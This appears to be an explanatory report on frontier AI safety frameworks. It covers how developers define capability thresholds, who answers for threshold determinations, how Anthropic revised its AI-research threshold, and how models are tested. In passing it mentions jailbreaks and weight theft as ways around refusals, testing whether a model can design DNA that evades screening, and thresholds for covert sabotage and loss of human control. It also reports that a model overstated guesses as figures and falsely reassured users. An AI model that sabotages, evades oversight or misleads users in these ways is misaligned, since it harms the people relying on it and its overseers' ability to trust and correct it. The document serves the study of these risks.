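# Capability Thresholds in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks and Who Answers When They Are Crossed

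## What a frontier safety framework is and what accountability means

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will manage severe risks from its most capable models. Most frameworks describe abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as the ability to guide a novice through building a biological weapon, and commit the developer to stronger safeguards once a model has those abilities. Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its users, limiting access to it, and protecting it from theft.

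Under a framework, someone inside the company must make the threshold determination, the formal judgement of whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. Someone must also judge whether the safeguards are good enough. Because the company usually stands to earn money from releasing the model, it matters whether the people who make these judgements have to answer for them, and to whom.

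### Frontier models and why developers test them

"Frontier" is a relative term. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024) apply it to general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". An earlier version of the definition referred to "today's most advanced models". Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that this change lets the frontier move as models improve.

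Developers test these models because they do not choose a model's abilities one by one, and they do not know in advance everything it will be able to do. Training adjusts the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, until the model performs well on a mass of data. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, compared this to a car industry in which any new car might spontaneously develop a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost. Many of the abilities are also dual-use. A model that helps chemists find new medicines may also help a terrorist find new toxins, so a developer cannot simply leave out the dangerous abilities.

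### The if-then idea

Frameworks rest on a promise that if a model has ability X, the developer will delay release or further development until safeguards Y are in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, gives an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The "if" is a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. In Karnofsky's rough numbers, this person has a college education but no deep expertise, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and a chance of success above 10 percent.

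The "then" has two parts because there are two ways to get around a model's refusals. Users can "jailbreak" the model, which means using prompts to get past its restrictions, so the developer may offer it only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get the advice. Anyone who has the model's weights can also remove the refusal training, so the developer must store the weights where terrorists are highly unlikely to reach them. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy or even keep the model.

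Testers cannot check the "if" directly because the ideal experiment would have volunteers build real weapons. They mostly use easier substitutes, such as questions about biology. A model that fails an easy test probably lacks the harder ability, but passing does not show that a model has it. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, requiring safeguards once tests indicate that the ability is near, though what counts as near is a matter of judgement.

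Part of the idea's appeal is political. People who expect dangerous models soon and people who expect them never can agree to the same if-then commitment, because it requires little if the condition is never met. But even Karnofsky, who advocates the idea, writes that voluntary commitments should not be expected to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a proposal from the group that originated the idea, makes an exception for a company that thinks its rivals' models pose an unacceptable danger. The company may continue, provided that it tells its employees, its board and the state that its own work is no longer safe. This exception leaves the company to decide whether to continue when competitive pressure is strongest.

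### From one proposal to twelve frameworks

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. It was the first company to adopt the approach, which it credited to ARC Evals, a nonprofit now called METR that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. Level 2 covered models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but gave no more practical help than a search engine. Level 3 covered models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed a low level of autonomy. If the company's safety measures fell behind its models, it would have to pause training. Only the board could change the policy, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside Anthropic's management.

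ARC Evals, now called METR, posted its own proposal a week later. It said a good policy has five parts: limits on capabilities, protections, evaluation, a planned response and accountability. On accountability, it asked how a developer ensures it keeps its commitments, how outsiders can verify this and criticise the policy, and how to prevent rushed or opaque changes. It did not ask what happens to a person who makes a bad decision.

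In December 2023 OpenAI (2023) issued a "beta" Preparedness Framework, under which it would grade each model from low to critical in four areas (cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; autonomy), both with and without safeguards. OpenAI would release a model only if its score with safeguards was medium or below, and would continue developing it only if that score was high or below. The chief executive or a designee would make these decisions, and the board could reverse them.

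Google DeepMind (2024) followed on 17 May 2024 with "Critical Capability Levels". The company aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better methods) and after every three months of fine-tuning. If a model came close to a level before the safeguards were ready, the company would hold back deployment or development, or add further protocols such as more precise tests. In the main text, the company uses "we" throughout and does not assign the decision to a specific office or committee.

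Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its residual risk, the risk left after safeguards, below those thresholds. The commitments, as recorded by the UK and Republic of Korea governments, also include a promise to develop "internal accountability and governance frameworks", which included "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to do so". The clause lets each company choose who holds those roles and gives no one outside the company the power to judge how the people in them perform.

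More organisations had signed by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In its December 2025 edition, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) counted twelve developers with published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. They include only ten of the sixteen original signatories. Of the other six, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI as having published nothing; IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework concerned on-device AI.

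METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve documents, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. It found accountability provisions in all twelve, but by a generous standard, since an intention to set up internal and external oversight was enough. Frameworks change quickly. Anthropic put eight versions of its policy into effect between September 2023 and May 2026, and METR's *Published company policies* already lists a ninth. Anyone holding a company to its rules therefore has to establish first which version was in effect at the time.

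### Capability, risk and compute thresholds

Companies mostly use capability thresholds, which describe something a model can do. For example, one of Google DeepMind's thresholds in 2024 was that a model is "capable of enabling an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks" on computer systems.

A risk threshold is a limit on harm and its probability taken together. In the simplest form one multiplies them:

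expected harm = probability × severity

A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people and a 1 in 10 yearly chance of a single death both amount to 0.1 expected deaths a year. Regulators who want to treat these cases differently can set a separate probability limit for each of several levels of severity. Koessler and colleagues report that this is the more common practice for risks of death. A well-known limit in US aviation is that the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

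A compute threshold counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 processor performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, so the EU figure equals about a year's work for a thousand of them at full speed. A developer can estimate the number before training starts, and outsiders can check it. But the number is a weak indicator of danger, and it becomes weaker each year as better algorithms achieve the same ability with less computation. Heim and Koessler recommend it only as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look.

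Risk is what ultimately matters, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably for AI. Koessler and colleagues propose using capability thresholds to work around this. A company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then maps the paths by which a model's abilities could lead to harm, works out the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and sets that level as its capability threshold. In 2024 they saw no sign that companies had taken the first step. In its November update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) still described risk thresholds as often implicit in companies' practices.

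This gap weakens accountability. A limit fixed in advance makes it harder for a company to decide after testing that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues concede that a fixed limit also gives the company a reason to produce low risk estimates. Without one, however, an executive can declare the residual risk low enough, and outsiders have no figure to check that claim against.

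### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Responsibility means having a task. Accountability means having to answer for how one carried it out, and liability means facing legal consequences such as fines or damages. In practice, one often exists without the others. For example, a head of safety may have the task of judging a model but never have to answer for that judgement. A company may also pay damages while everyone who made the decision keeps their job and bonus.

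The most useful definition of accountability comes from the study of government. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a parliament, a court, an auditor or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

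Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the possibility of consequences. Some think explanation and debate are enough. Bovens argues that consequences must be possible, even if none follow, because that possibility separates being held to account from the "non-committal provision of information". The consequences need not be formal, so a ruined career counts, as does a forum's veto. The forum also doesn't have to impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman can expose a failure and leave parliament to act.

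On this definition, a company that publishes hundreds of pages about a new model is transparent, but it is not accountable unless some particular body can question it about them and act on the answers. Bovens also distinguishes accountability from control, which includes orders and rules set in advance. The companion article *Two Concepts of Accountability* separates accountability as a virtue, a quality for which an organisation is praised, from accountability as a mechanism through which a forum holds an actor to account. The Seoul text states that organisations "are accountable" but identifies no such forum, so its usage is closer to the virtue.

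Bovens had European public bodies in mind, and private companies have no parliament above them. But what he calls the problem of many hands applies to companies almost unchanged. So many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell who was responsible for it. A threshold determination may pass through testers, security staff, an advisory group and several executives. Bovens lists four ways for a forum to cope. It can treat the organisation as a single actor, which avoids having to identify who was responsible but may leave every individual without consequences. It can hold the person at the top answerable for everything, or any member answerable for the whole. Or it can judge each person by what he or she did, which Bovens considers morally the most adequate course, though it requires somebody to reconstruct what happened inside the organisation.

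An accountable officer is a named senior person who must make a decision, explain it and bear consequences for it. The company settles beforehand whose decision it is, in an attempt to combine the clarity of the second method with the fairness of the last. Whether a given arrangement achieves both depends on the answers to five questions.

1. **Is there a named person?** If not, a forum can address only the company, and the problem of many hands returns.
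2. **Can that person stop the model?** It makes little sense to demand a justification from someone who could only advise. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework the chief executive could block a release, while the company's safety advisers could recommend that it wait.
3. **Does the person get evidence that does not depend on those who want to release?** Bovens's definition does not require this. The if-then structure does, because the whole promise hangs on a finding of fact, and a half-hearted test makes a model look safer than it is.
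4. **Can someone else question the decision?** That someone is the forum. It needs enough information to ask good questions and enough independence to ask unwelcome ones.
5. **Does a bad decision cost the person anything?** The cost may be a post, money, reputation or a legal penalty. A delayed release costs a company revenue at once, whereas a reckless one may do no visible harm for a long time, or ever, so an executive who faces no personal consequence has most of the incentives on one side.

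## How capability thresholds are defined

No one can be held accountable for a threshold determination unless the threshold was clearly defined before testing began. A company that writes only "dangerous ability" can interpret the phrase to suit any result, so developers describe the ability in some detail. For misuse, the description usually covers a harm scenario, who carries it out, what tools they would have without the model, how much the model helps them, and the scale of the harm. Changing any one of these can change whether the same model crosses the threshold.

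### The parts of a biological threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. It contains two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic calls CB-1 (known weapons) and CB-2 (novel weapons) in its assessment of the model Claude Mythos 5.1. CB-2 is easier to analyze because Anthropic defines most of its terms in footnotes.

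In this scenario, a well-resourced team develops and uses a new weapon that can cause an event comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The team might have millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from leading programmes. If the best AI models were those of 2023, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace that specialist throughout the project.

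The fixed baseline matters because models improve in small steps. If Anthropic compared each model with the previous one, every model might add only a little and none would ever cross the threshold, whereas small additions accumulate against a fixed baseline. OpenAI also uses a fixed baseline, but with an earlier date. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has the tools of 2021. A fixed baseline also keeps the threshold separate from marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what other developers' models already pose. A model can cross CB-2 even if several competitors already sell models with the same ability.

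Anthropic adopted this wording in May 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in effect from April, required only that the model significantly help threat actors, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing, but the weapon had to threaten damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic thus lowered the required scale of harm and raised the required degree of help. A model that sped up every stage of such a team's work without replacing its best specialist would have given enough help under the old wording but not under the new one. Anthropic explained that it wanted to "better track the threat model of concern", which leaves open whether the threshold rose or fell overall.

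CB-1 concerns much weaker actors. A model meets this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and to use it. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 capabilities.

Anthropic attaches no number to "significantly", although Karnofsky's if-then example included one. Two honest testers could therefore watch the same volunteers do somewhat better with a model's help and disagree about whether the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will settle the question, and that developers may differ greatly over what counts as good risk assessment. It would prefer that third parties decide whether each developer's arguments are adequate.

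### Current thresholds by domain

The table paraphrases the three developers' thresholds. "Misaligned" in the fifth row means a model pursues goals its developer did not intend.

| Domain | Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) | OpenAI (Preparedness Framework, April 2025) | Google DeepMind (version 3, September 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background make or obtain and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | High: gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale; the level also covers nuclear and radiological weapons |
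| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Replaces a world-leading specialist for a well-resourced team | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a biological threat without human involvement | No separate level |
| Cyber attacks | None | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
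| AI research | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation | High: equals giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automates AI research, or delivers a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Acceleration: AI progress becomes substantially faster than in the past. Automation: can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost |
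| Misaligned AI | Could plausibly carry out sabotage that greatly and irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe | None | Can reason and act covertly enough that the company cannot rule out a loss of human control |
| Manipulation | None | None | Can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high |

Under OpenAI's two levels, a High capability could widen existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability could open new ones. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. In May 2026, the company also issued a Frontier Governance Framework with three tiers. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework has Tracked Capability Levels as well as Critical Capability Levels. A statement that a model has "reached a level" therefore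 means little unless the reader knows which document defines the level.

The gaps differ from company to company. Anthropic has no threshold for manipulation, for nuclear and radiological weapons, or for cyber attacks, the domain in which OpenAI rated its Astra models Critical in 2026. Anthropic may still address risks outside the table. It puts legal requirements that go beyond its policy into separate documents, and it also assessed Mythos 5.1 under a Frontier Compliance Framework.

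OpenAI graded persuasion in its 2023 framework and dropped the category in 2025. It moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of research topics that have no thresholds. The list also includes behaviours such as a model undermining its own safeguards. Google DeepMind covers every row in some form, but its terms are broad. To apply a phrase like "additional expected harm at severe scale", a tester must judge who the likely attackers are and how much damage they would do, as well as what the model can do.

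Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI depends on how a model is used as well as what it can do. A model meets it only if people rely on the model heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets, and the model has a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. A model can therefore cross the threshold without changing, for example when staff put it in charge of training its successor. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to systems that AI companies use extensively themselves, since those systems could influence how the next models are trained and tamper with the evidence about their safety. Developers have some control over whether a model crosses this kind of threshold, because they can restrict its access.

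Companies can set very different thresholds for the same danger. Anthropic sets its threshold for AI research at twice the normal pace, while OpenAI's Critical level requires about five times the 2024 pace. A company whose research had sped up threefold would exceed Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's.

### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

In its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of the scenarios that lead to them. This makes marginal risk part of the definition, since a model that gives attackers the same help as a rival's model does not count as dangerous on that account. Similarly, in its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025), Amazon compares the model with other publicly available research and tools. Its baseline therefore moves each time someone publishes a stronger tool, and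 small increases in capability that would add up against a fixed baseline can go unnoticed.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) grades a model from low to critical in each domain, similar to OpenAI's approach in 2023. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) is the outlier because it sets numerical limits on behaviour, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests and lying less than half the time on a test of honesty. These limits are easy to check, but they apply to a model with its refusals in place. A model with very dangerous abilities can therefore pass if it refuses reliably, even if the theft of its weights would be disastrous.

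### Anthropic's automated-research threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research has the most explicit arithmetic. It broadly covers AI systems that fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research, because models are probably strongest there, progress is easier to assess, and faster AI research could bring on all the other dangers sooner.

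A company can meet the threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to advance at double the normal rate. It must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of this. It must also seem likely that progress will accelerate further if the trend continues.

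Doubling the rate has a particular meaning because progress in AI multiplies from year to year. In Anthropic's example, a developer triples the computing power it uses for training in a year and also triples the efficiency of its methods. Together these give a 9-fold rise in effective compute. Double the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one:

9 × 9 = 81

An 18-fold rise, which one gets by simply doubling the 9, would fall well short. The general formula for the speed-up is

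speed-up = log(actual yearly growth) ÷ log(normal yearly growth)

so an 81-fold rise gives exactly 2, and an 18-fold rise gives only about 1.3.

Anthropic warns that this is different from doubling researchers' productivity. In the example, if computing power keeps tripling each year and AI can help improve only the methods, the methods must contribute 81 ÷ 3 = 27-fold growth. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, they have to improve at three times their old rate.

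In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) arrives at a similar figure, 2.5 to 3 times, and estimates how much labour that would require. Research takes computing power for experiments as well as labour. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, the rate of improvement rises only with the square root of labour, so improving methods three times as fast takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the initial requirement at four to nine times. The requirement then grows because a faster pace uses up the easy ideas sooner, and Cotra's rough estimate for late 2026 is about ten times. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the assumption of equal weights. It would be higher if experiments mattered more than labour.

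#### Why an offsetting speed-up does not count

AI could double the pace of research compared with a world without AI and still leave the overall pace where it was. Suppose chips run short or good ideas become harder to find, so that without AI a company's progress would slow from 9-fold to 3-fold a year. If AI tools bring it back up to 9-fold, they have doubled the pace, because 3-fold annual progress would take two years to reach 9-fold.

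This does not meet the threshold under version 3.4. The pace must be double the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three model generations. The company in the example meets only the first condition.

Anthropic says the threshold should capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", a loop in which AI builds better AI, which then speeds up the next round. If a slowdown elsewhere keeps cancelling the gain from AI, there may be good reason to expect the trend to continue rather than accelerate.

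This is a sensible account of what the threshold is for, but the exclusion can leave a company unprepared when a slowdown ends. If the chip shortage in the example ended while the AI tools stayed as useful as before, progress would jump from 9-fold to 81-fold a year, with no warning from the company's threshold. Anthropic can guard against this only if it foresees the end of the slowdown, since its threshold counts expected as well as observed acceleration. Whatever the pace of progress, people may also lose track of what AI is doing once it does much of the research. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI covers that danger at least partly.

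#### How much depends on the baseline and on forecasts

Whether the pace has doubled depends on the baseline. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that in August Anthropic was fairly confident that its speed-up in 2025 came from factors other than AI. If that is right, and the faster pace lasted for three model generations, then 2025 sets the baseline, and Anthropic would have to double that pace, rather than the slower one before it, to reach the threshold.

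The measurement is uncertain too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more guarded about the models of 15 July, calling it plausible that they had crossed it. Zinner adds that, by METR's calculation, the figures in Anthropic's private report implied a speed-up of 1.97, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards no on whether the threshold had been crossed. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the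 uncertainty in either number, so in practice somebody has to judge whether the threshold has been crossed.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in a filing with the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold. It relied on the word "expect", basing its statement on its overall rate of progress and what it foresaw from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones. There is a good reason to allow this, since, as Zinner points out, by the time benchmark results show a faster trend, the research behind them has already happened. But Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Without those details, outsiders can't dispute the forecast nearly as well as they could dispute a measurement if they had the data.

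### How Anthropic redefined the threshold

Anthropic introduced an AI-research threshold in version 2.0 of its policy, in October 2024, and has rewritten it four times. A model would cross the original threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, or if it caused a dramatic acceleration in "effective scaling", the growth of effective compute. Anthropic estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year on average from 2018 to 2024, so two years of growth in a single year would be roughly a 1,000-fold increase.

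Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), in effect from March 2025, split the two alternatives into separate levels. Entry-level automation became the lower level, AI R&D-4, and dramatic acceleration became the higher one. The company made the change to clarify which capabilities would require safeguards beyond those it was then preparing.

Within a year, the lower level, AI R&D-4, had become hard to assess. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling it out with confidence was increasingly difficult and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) came into force without that level. The remaining threshold applied to a model that "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

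The timing invites suspicion, since Anthropic removed the threshold it was finding hardest to stay below, but much of what that threshold required survived. If a model had crossed AI R&D-4, Anthropic would have had to make a case that it had dealt with the risks from misaligned models. In version 3.0, Anthropic recommended such a case at a new sabotage threshold, an earlier form of the misaligned AI threshold. It had already promised to write sabotage reports for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. The change did remove an early warning. Anthropic wrote that it might be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds, and version 3.4 still includes that remark but no such threshold.

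Readers soon noticed that to "compress two years" of progress could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1, in April. By Cotra's estimate, this is a much higher bar, because it takes roughly a tenfold increase in labour instead of a twofold one. Anthropic also replaced the 2018 to 2024 baseline with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and added AI replacing its whole research staff as an alternative way to meet the threshold. On its website, Anthropic described the change as a clarification that did not significantly alter the policy's substance, but in the policy's changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold.

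The April wording would have counted an offsetting speed-up, because it compared actual progress only with a world without AI. Anthropic ruled out that reading in version 3.4 in July by adding the comparison with the fastest pace it had observed. It also tightened the last condition, which now requires that the trend seem likely to lead to greater acceleration. Under version 3.1, it was enough that the trend "could lead" to it. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

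The April and July revisions both ruled out a reading under which Anthropic would have crossed the threshold sooner. Each has a reasonable explanation, and the rewording did not delay the declaration for long, since Anthropic declared the threshold met four months after the last change. Still, it is a problem that Anthropic was revising the definition while its own figures were approaching the threshold.

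### A proposal for shared limits

These thresholds cannot be compared across companies, because each developer writes its own and measures itself against its own past. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed instead that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

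They suggested a yardstick that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki: perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a passage piece by piece and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Perplexity summarises the probabilities *p* that it gave to the *N* pieces that actually came next:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

where *p*ₙ stands for the last of the *N* probabilities. If a model gave probability 1/2 to one correct word and 1/8 to the next, the product is 1/16, and with two words the perplexity is the square root of 16, or 4. The model was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Perfect prediction would give a perplexity of 1, so a lower number means a better model.

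Perplexity is attractive because developers already compute a closely related number when they train a model, and anyone with the same text and access to the model's probabilities can check a reported perplexity. But unlike the biological threshold, a perplexity threshold includes no attacker, scenario or scale of harm, so it cannot show which dangers a model poses. In this respect it is closer to a compute threshold.

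Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but raised three objections. One is that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. A model that works for hours on a software project needs to plan, use tools and recover from mistakes, and its skill at predicting ordinary text is only loosely related to how well it does these things.

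Kaplan also argued that the measure is easy to game. A developer facing a limit on ability would want its model to look worse at prediction. Training a model to be a chat assistant, for example, can make it worse at predicting ordinary text while making it more useful.

The remaining objection is that developers could keep making their models more capable after reaching the limit. Kaplan expects them to turn to more reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out actions and receives rewards for success. This can make a model much better at its tasks while hardly changing its perplexity, so a developer could do it and stay within the agreed number.

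## How a developer judges whether a model has crossed a threshold

A developer cannot test directly whether a model would help someone build a weapon, so it judges from indirect evidence. It runs automated tests, tries to draw out the model's full ability, asks experts to try to misuse the model, and may invite outside organisations to test it too. Anthropic used all of these methods for Claude Mythos 5.1. It tested several snapshots of the model saved at different points in training, and based its final determination on the version it planned to release and the trend across the earlier snapshots.

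### From test results to a judgement

Automated tests are proxies for the dangerous work. For known biological weapons, Anthropic used long planning tasks about acquiring a pathogen, virology questions with images, and a test of whether the model could design DNA fragments that evade DNA manufacturers' screening. For novel weapons, it used design problems from ordinary biotechnology that require similar skills. In one, the model had to predict and design RNA sequences, and Anthropic compared its results with those of 57 people skilled in both biology and machine learning.

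A low score on such a test may only mean that the model refused to answer or that the testers prompted it badly. Developers therefore try to draw out everything the model can do, a practice they call elicitation. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required testers to assume that attackers might jailbreak the model or steal its weights. They had to test versions without safety training and consider how much better the model might do with the extra software, further training and expert prompting available to a realistic attacker.

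For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran much of the weapons testing on an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot without safeguards. Even this version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, though Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

Even thorough testing reveals only the abilities that testers managed to elicit from the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* therefore treats a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on the abilities that may emerge in real use. But to conclude that a model is below a threshold, a developer needs an upper bound, and better elicitation can only raise the lower bound.

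In red-teaming, people try to get dangerous help from the model. Anthropic's experts worked through catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rated its help on a scale from 0 (no better than a textbook or web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, which meant the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Because there were so few experts and their ratings differed so much, the result depends heavily on whom the company hires.

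Anthropic also commissioned a defensive exercise. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a way to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered pathogen. Two teams included specialists in plant disease. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. On this evidence, the model had largely closed the gap between a generalist and an ordinary specialist, but the threshold for novel weapons is about whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist.

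The reviewers also found that Mythos 5.1 made errors of scale, presented guesses as figures and reassured users about real obstacles until they challenged it. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors. These errors matter most for the known-weapons threshold, CB-1, because a novice is likely to carry them forward. A team of experts would catch more of them, so the more important weakness for the novel-weapons threshold, CB-2, is that the model rarely produced original ideas.

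Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, but outside evaluators also contributed to its determinations. No formula combines this evidence into an answer. OpenAI describes its determination as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". That evidence includes how sound the tests were.

### What failed tests can rule out

OpenAI states that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them does not prove that it has. This is because, as Karnofsky noted, the tests are usually easier than the dangerous ability.

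Anthropic used this logic for its AI-research thresholds in 2025. The company considered it enough to show that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, because a model that failed at those could hardly automate the job of an entry-level researcher. Tests of this kind stop being useful just as models become capable enough to worry about. Once a model succeeded at the tasks, Anthropic had to start testing for the full ability, which is much harder to measure.

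Failure leaves some uncertainty too, as an illustrative example shows. Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks and fails them all. Let *p* be its true success rate on tasks of this kind, and suppose that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of failing *n* tasks in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

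For 20 tasks the bound is about 14 percent, which means that a model with a true success rate of 14 percent would still fail all 20 tasks in about one test out of twenty. The table also shows the chance that someone using a model with that success rate would succeed at least once in ten attempts.

| Tasks attempted, all failed | Upper bound on the true success rate | Chance of at least one success in ten attempts at that rate |
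| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | about 14% | about 78% |
| 60 | about 5% | about 39% |
| 300 | about 1% | about 10% |

Somebody still has to decide which of these rates is low enough. That depends partly on whether an attacker can try again and recognise success. A hacker can see at once whether an attack program works and can keep asking for another version, while someone following a flawed laboratory protocol may not discover the mistake for weeks. The decision-maker also has to judge whether the tasks resemble the real work, and whether attackers could get better results from the model than the testers did. If better prompting doubled the success rate, a bound of 5 percent would become 10 percent, and more testing with the old prompts would not reveal the increase.

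High scores on the separate steps of a project also do not show that a model could guide someone from beginning to end. If a project has ten steps and the model gets each one right 90 percent of the time, it completes the whole project only about 35 percent of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35) when nobody catches its mistakes.

### Google's alert thresholds

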